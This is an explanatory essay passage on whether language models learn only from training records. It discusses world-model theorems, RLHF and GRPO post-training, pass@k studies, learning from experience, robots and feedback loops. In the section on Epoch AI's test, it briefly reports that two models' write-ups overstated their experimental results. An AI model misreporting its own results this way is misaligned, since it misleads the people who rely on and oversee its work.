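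The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. Agents that act partly at random reveal less accurate probabilities, because they can mix strategies without learning exactly which is best. If every state of the world looks the same to an agent, its choices may reveal nothing. Both versions of the theorem establish that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in the philosopher's sense.

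They also point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new surroundings. Suppose an agent has a barometer but cannot touch the needle. To reach its goals, it only has to know how the needle and the air pressure change together after each of its actions, not which of them moves the other. But if somebody pins the needle in place, the agent needs to know that the pressure moves the needle, or it will keep expecting fine weather while a storm comes in.

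## How far current systems still learn only from records

Premise 1, that a model learns only from the sequences in its training data, describes base models. The chatbots and agents people use in 2026 have had further training. In some of it, the model produces an output, receives a response and changes as a result. What it can learn this way depends on where the response comes from.

### Where the response comes from

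Post-training often begins with imitation. People write or choose good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these with the ordinary next-token loss. The model still takes no action, so these answers are more records.

In reinforcement learning from human ratings, the model writes answers and people say which they prefer. Asking people about every answer would be too slow, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model to score highly with the reward model, as *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes. The language model now acts, but the feedback comes from a network trained on records of people's opinions. If the language model recommends a way to store apples, its score depends on what the raters believe about apples, and nobody has to test the method.

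David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, call this kind of rating "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the score depends on the cake itself. Silver and Sutton call that a grounded reward, even though it still comes from a person.

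The third method is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant way to post-train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares the attempts:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

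Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable.

The reward can come from different sources. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual checks: comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution and running code on tests. An answer key is a record, and training rewards any mistakes it contains. A proof checker works out whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to know beforehand whether the theorem is true. With code, a programmer chooses the tests, but the results come from running the program.

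| Stage of training | What the model produces | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, or imitation of chosen answers | Probabilities for recorded tokens | The record |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | An answer | Raters' opinions, usually through a reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | A solution | A stored answer |
| Reinforcement learning with a proof checker | A formal proof | The rules of logic |
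| Reinforcement learning with running code | A program | What the program does on somebody's tests |
| Reinforcement learning on a robot | A movement | The robot's surroundings and somebody's definition of success |

The training loss alone doesn't determine whether a system learns only from records. In rejection fine-tuning, a model attempts problems, a checker discards the failed attempts, and the model trains on the rest by next-token prediction. A model trained on an encyclopedia has the same objective, but here the checker has selected the data from the model's own attempts.

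### Programs and apples

A model trained by running code works with the programs themselves. It can change one line, run the program again and compare the results. Because everything else stays the same, the change must have caused any difference, which makes this a cleaner experiment than the hospital's coin toss. Bender and Koller's imagined Java model had no results from running programs.

A model still learns about apples only through records. Suppose it writes a program that predicts when apples will ripen, and the program passes every test. If the expected dates came from a grower's table, passing shows only that the program agrees with the table. To learn from the apples themselves, the model would need feedback that depends on them, such as harvest reports from growers who followed its advice. Silver and Sutton suggest many measurements that could serve as rewards, including crop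 yields, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. These are also records, but they would be records of something the model had influenced.

Premise 1 is therefore false of many current systems when they learn about programs and formal proofs, but still close to true when they learn about physical objects such as apples. Sutton makes a similar distinction in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He says that mathematics is largely computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned" through the consequences of actions.

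Some of what a model learns from programs may carry over to other settings. Changing one thing at a time would also help in an orchard, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can apply a strategy for experiments to causal links it has never seen. The model would still need to experiment in an orchard or have someone else's results from one.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

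Contact with a checker might teach a model to do new things, or it might only make the model do more reliably what prediction training had already made possible. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

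A model can solve more problems than another when each gets one attempt per problem (k = 1), but fewer when k is large. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 50% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model still solves 50%, while the base model solves 99.9%.

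Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, mostly made a model choose its existing good solutions more often. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

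*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 base models with their post-trained versions on agent tasks. The researchers expected these tasks to be different, because web text contains few examples of a model using tools over many steps. They gave the base models a simple program to help them call tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 resembled the imaginary example.

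| Result over 128 attempts at each task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The developers of these models had not fully disclosed how they trained them, so some of the change may come from imitation. Oh and colleagues turned off explicit reasoning in the post-trained models where they could, which probably lowered the models' scores in the main comparison.

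GRPO's formula gives one reason why a model might not learn to solve new problems. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by showing models worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, 20 in each round, before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

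That gain began with a teacher's solutions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides better evidence that a checker can be enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on chains of simple rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The network then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and was rewarded only for reaching the right letter in the right format. On the harder problems, a solution written one step at a time would exceed the length limit.

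Reinforcement learning first made the network better at single steps. Later the network began to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The base network had solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained one could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could confirm that the new shortcuts were valid. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits.

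Rejection fine-tuning worked less well, although it used the same kind of reward. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, by making the steps that are common in them less probable.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the base model can already do. In Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to improve models that could carry out every basic step but never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples of combined steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models shown two-part problems could learn by reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts, while models shown only single parts made no progress. Both results fit those of Abdulsalam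 and colleagues, whose network had seen long chains of steps in pretraining. However, *Select and Improve* also cites an earlier study that found reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

Most of these experiments used small models or artificial problems, so they don't establish how much reinforcement learning adds at the scale of the leading companies. Either way, Premise 1 fails for checkable tasks, because a base model that succeeds once in 128 attempts may not be able to identify the correct one, and the checker supplies that information. But each check supplies very little, about 0.29 bits on average if 5% of attempts succeed, and a single attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, as Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025).

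### Experience and starting knowledge

Silver and Sutton think learning from experience will eventually dwarf learning from human data. They argue that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. They also worry that systems trained on human data may inherit human mistakes. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them, and without similar feedback, Silver and Sutton write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

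AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal proofs, started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton goes further and denies that prediction gives a model useful starting knowledge. He argues that starting knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and a language model has nothing to check its guesses against. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He overstates the contrast, because a log of a computer session contains commands followed by what the computer printed, and a model trained on it has to predict what happened after somebody acted. Sutton is more convincing when he says that a model in use doesn't learn from surprises. It can take an unexpected result into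 account for the rest of a conversation, but its parameters stay the same.

Patel replies that imitation makes learning from experience possible, because nobody could have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in an October 2025 post, reprinted by MarketNews, in which he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". Animals are born with much of what they need, and prediction training gives a network a rough substitute for that inheritance.

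A network with random parameters outputs random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts to produce one particular 20-token answer. If it were trained with GRPO, practically every group of attempts would fail, and the network would learn nothing from them. When a program plays Go against itself, however, one side wins even if both play at random, so the program can learn from the first game. That helps explain how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, could start without human games and become the stronger player. Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, did start from human proofs.

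Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that investors value Silver's at $5 billion and that it is pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton's laboratory aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

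### Two results from 2026

In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. No record contained this result, so what a model can discover in mathematics is not limited to what is in the records it learns from.

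The disproof fits Silver and Sutton's prediction that AI would go beyond human data, but it doesn't show that experience was responsible. The answer followed from the axioms of geometry, much as Brahe's tables already contained evidence about gravity. A model could in principle reach it by combining what mathematicians had written, by practising on other problems, or both, and the disproof alone doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed. It also required no measurements, so it is little evidence of what a model can find out about apples.

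Epoch AI, a research group, tested something closer to empirical science in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models had to invent a method for training neural networks that worked as well as a recent human method they had not seen. They could run experiments, which cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results.

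These models could change a training procedure and see what happened, so they had the contact that premise 3 says a model lacks. They struggled to decide what to try and what to conclude. Silver and Sutton could reply that good experimenters need much more experience with experiments than these models had. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better, though they didn't fully solve the task either. This suggests that reading about a discovery can help more than being free to experiment, although the newer models may also have been more capable in general.

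### Robots and interactive world models

A robot has physical contact with the world, which a coding model lacks. If it grips a cup badly, the cup slips, regardless of what people have written about cups. But Pezzulo and colleagues report that developers train the models behind robots mostly on data that people selected. The robot may then explore for itself, but this stage is typically much shorter.

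*Orca*, the network that predicts the latent of the next video frame, was trained on far more video than robot data. Its developers collected 125,000 hours of video of people, robots and natural scenes, and used about a tenth of it. To control a two-armed robot, they trained an added module on 200 recorded runs of each of five tasks. If each run lasted five minutes, which is only a guess, the 1,000 runs would total about 83 hours, less than 1% of the video used. None of this training involved the robot's own trial and error. The module learned to reproduce the recorded movements while the main network stayed fixed, so the runs did not change what the network had learned from video.

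LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Orca's main network doesn't quite fit that description, because it is trained on video paired with descriptions of events rather than with its own movements.

The same article describes Overworld, a company building video-game worlds that adapt as a character moves through them. An interactive world model like this generates what comes next in response to an action, and a robot's control program could practise inside it. Such practice is inexpensive and doesn't risk breaking real cups. But if the world model learned only from recordings, the data-processing inequality implies that practice inside it cannot reveal anything about real cups that the recordings and the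 model's design left out. Practice can also teach the robot the world model's mistakes. A robot that practised inside one of the video generators from the flip test could wrongly learn that a few millimetres of overhang hardly matter.

### When a model's output returns as data

Even a model that never trains on a checker or a robot affects the world once people use it. Kulveit and colleagues, who treat each token as a tiny action, list four routes: people publish the model's text, carry out its plans, feed its output to other software, and pick up ideas from it that change how they think and write.

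For the model to learn from these actions, their effects have to reach its training data. Kulveit and colleagues expected this to happen in three ways, each faster and more direct than the one before:

1. Web pages containing a model's output end up in the data for its successor.
2. Developers use conversations with users to train later versions of the same model.
3. The model updates continuously as users respond.

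The slowest route already existed in 2023, when LLaVA-1.5 learned from GPT-4's picture descriptions, mistakes included. But that was copying and not experiment.

Suppose a chatbot tells a million people to clean their kettles with vinegar. Some try it and write about how it went. Others repeat the advice online without trying it. A later model trained on this text learns partly from what happened to real kettles and partly from the earlier model's output, usually without labels to distinguish them. The repeated advice can therefore look like independent support. The later model also can't easily infer what the advice changed, because its training data don't show who received it.

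Kulveit and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They require successive models to be similar enough for a later one to identify with an earlier one, and they compare a model that cannot tell its own output from other input to a person with delusions of control. The web loop is therefore interaction only in a weak sense. The model affects the world and some effects return, but it can rarely match an effect to the action that caused it, and nobody chose the actions to learn anything from them.

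Conversations with users are better evidence. If a chatbot suggests cleaning a kettle with vinegar and the user writes back that it left a smell, the transcript records both the advice and the result. A developer who trains the next version on that transcript lets it learn indirectly from what happened to the kettle. But users decide whether to report back, and those whose kettles came out clean may have no reason to.
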